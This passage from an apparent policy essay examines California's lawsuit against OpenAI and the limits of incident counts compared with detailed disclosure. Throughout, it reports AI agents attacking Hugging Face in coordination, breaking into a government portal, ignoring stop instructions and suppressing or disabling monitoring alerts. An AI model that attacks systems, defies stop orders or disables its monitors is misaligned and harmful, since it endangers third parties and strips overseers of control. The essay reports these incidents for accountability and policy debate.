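The figure resembles the totals that state offices will publish, except that it names the company. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state says the number is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. In September, OpenAI had published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour along with its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. If the state's figure is right, the Hugging Face incident was one of many failures of control, few of which the public had heard about.

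But a reader can't tell what the 80 events were. The complaint says OpenAI "lost control" of its agents, while the attorney general's office also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). These descriptions aren't equivalent, because an agent that ignored an instruction to stop inside a sealed test environment would be out of control but might not have attacked anything. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

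The number also has no time period, severity scale or measure of exposure attached, so readers can't calculate a rate from it or compare it fairly with a rival's. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and it is unclear from the complaint's opening summary whether OpenAI counted that as one loss of control or hundreds.

The state already disputes OpenAI's claim that no other incident was as serious as the one at Hugging Face, pointing to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. To judge the severity of that break-in, a reader would need to know what data the agent reached, whether it changed anything and how soon the Australian government found out, but a total count of incidents doesn't include these details.

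*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general accused the company of withholding details of dozens of other incidents. If that is true, a law enforcement office with subpoena power has little more than a total for most of these incidents, and it went to court because it did not consider that enough.

### What the detailed reports added

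The public can learn far more about the one attack that OpenAI and others described in detail than about the rest of the 80.

| Question | Count of over 80 | Public reports on the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Not stated | Mainly an internal research model, along with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How did the agents organise? | Not stated | About 1,200 found the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
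| Were there earlier warnings? | There were other incidents, without dates | OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs |
| What will the company change? | Not stated | Tighter network access, isolated testing and faster alerts |
| Did managers respond well? | Not stated | The outside investigators agreed not to examine this |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which corrected an impression from July, when Bloomberg reported that three models were involved. Dubach argues that such updates don't mean public reporting has failed, provided the company dates them and explains what changed. People can also check a detailed account against other evidence, such as Hugging Face's version in this case, whereas a wrong total is much harder to spot.

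The report also contained findings that other developers could use. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but other laboratories could repeat the comparison on their own models. The public settings are not a complete solution, because developers also need to test models without safeguards to learn the worst they could do.

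OpenAI promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem wasn't resolved. Outsiders can now ask whether the company kept these promises, much as the Midas Project did with the missing risk tiers.

Arnold and Llerena describe another benefit of publication. Within days of the first announcements, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly asked how secure the test environment had been and what instructions the agents had received. A state office with few technical staff might not have thought of all these questions. The short statement that SB 53 requires could have left most of them unanswered.

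All this detail concerns a single incident, and circumstances determined which one. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long once both companies knew who was responsible. The total includes failures that no outsider noticed, but it gives very little information about each event. A reader who had only the total would not have known that OpenAI missed warnings before one of them. The detailed reports, however, gave no idea of how many other incidents there were.

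### Whether the lawsuit will discourage disclosure

The events of 2026 can be read as a success for voluntary publication. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators told the public about an attack that, in the state's view, nobody had to report. Under a strict duty of confidentiality, OpenAI might have sent the same information to an official and published nothing, which could have left the public worse off.

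The lawsuit can also be read as showing companies that what they publish voluntarily can be used against them in court. According to NPR, the state drew on OpenAI's own disclosures. Its complaint contrasts them with the company's earlier assurances about testing and monitoring. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In September the attorney general said he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but in November he sued only OpenAI.

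The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Courts may count violations differently, but if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. The state's other demands, which include giving up profits and changing how it tests its models, are a greater threat to the company.

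Some evidence suggests that legal pressure had not stopped OpenAI from disclosing safety problems before the lawsuit. The attorney general opened his investigation in September. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The attorney general cited both publications against the company. OpenAI published them before he sued, so they don't show how the lawsuit will affect what it discloses.

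The state also accuses OpenAI of giving misleading assurances and leaving out details about other incidents, so a company that responded to the complaint by publishing less could weaken its position on those points. Companies will be most tempted to stay silent about failures inside a test environment, because there is no victim who might reveal them.

Legal protection could help, depending on what it covers. Moran's bill would protect a confidential incident report from use in court, but not a blog post or a public technical report on the same event. A cautious lawyer might then advise a company to report everything to the government without publishing any of it, leaving the public less informed even as the government learned more. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a public account as well.

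The lawsuit may still produce more information than the law or OpenAI has so far. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public will get that account only if the case isn't settled before trial.
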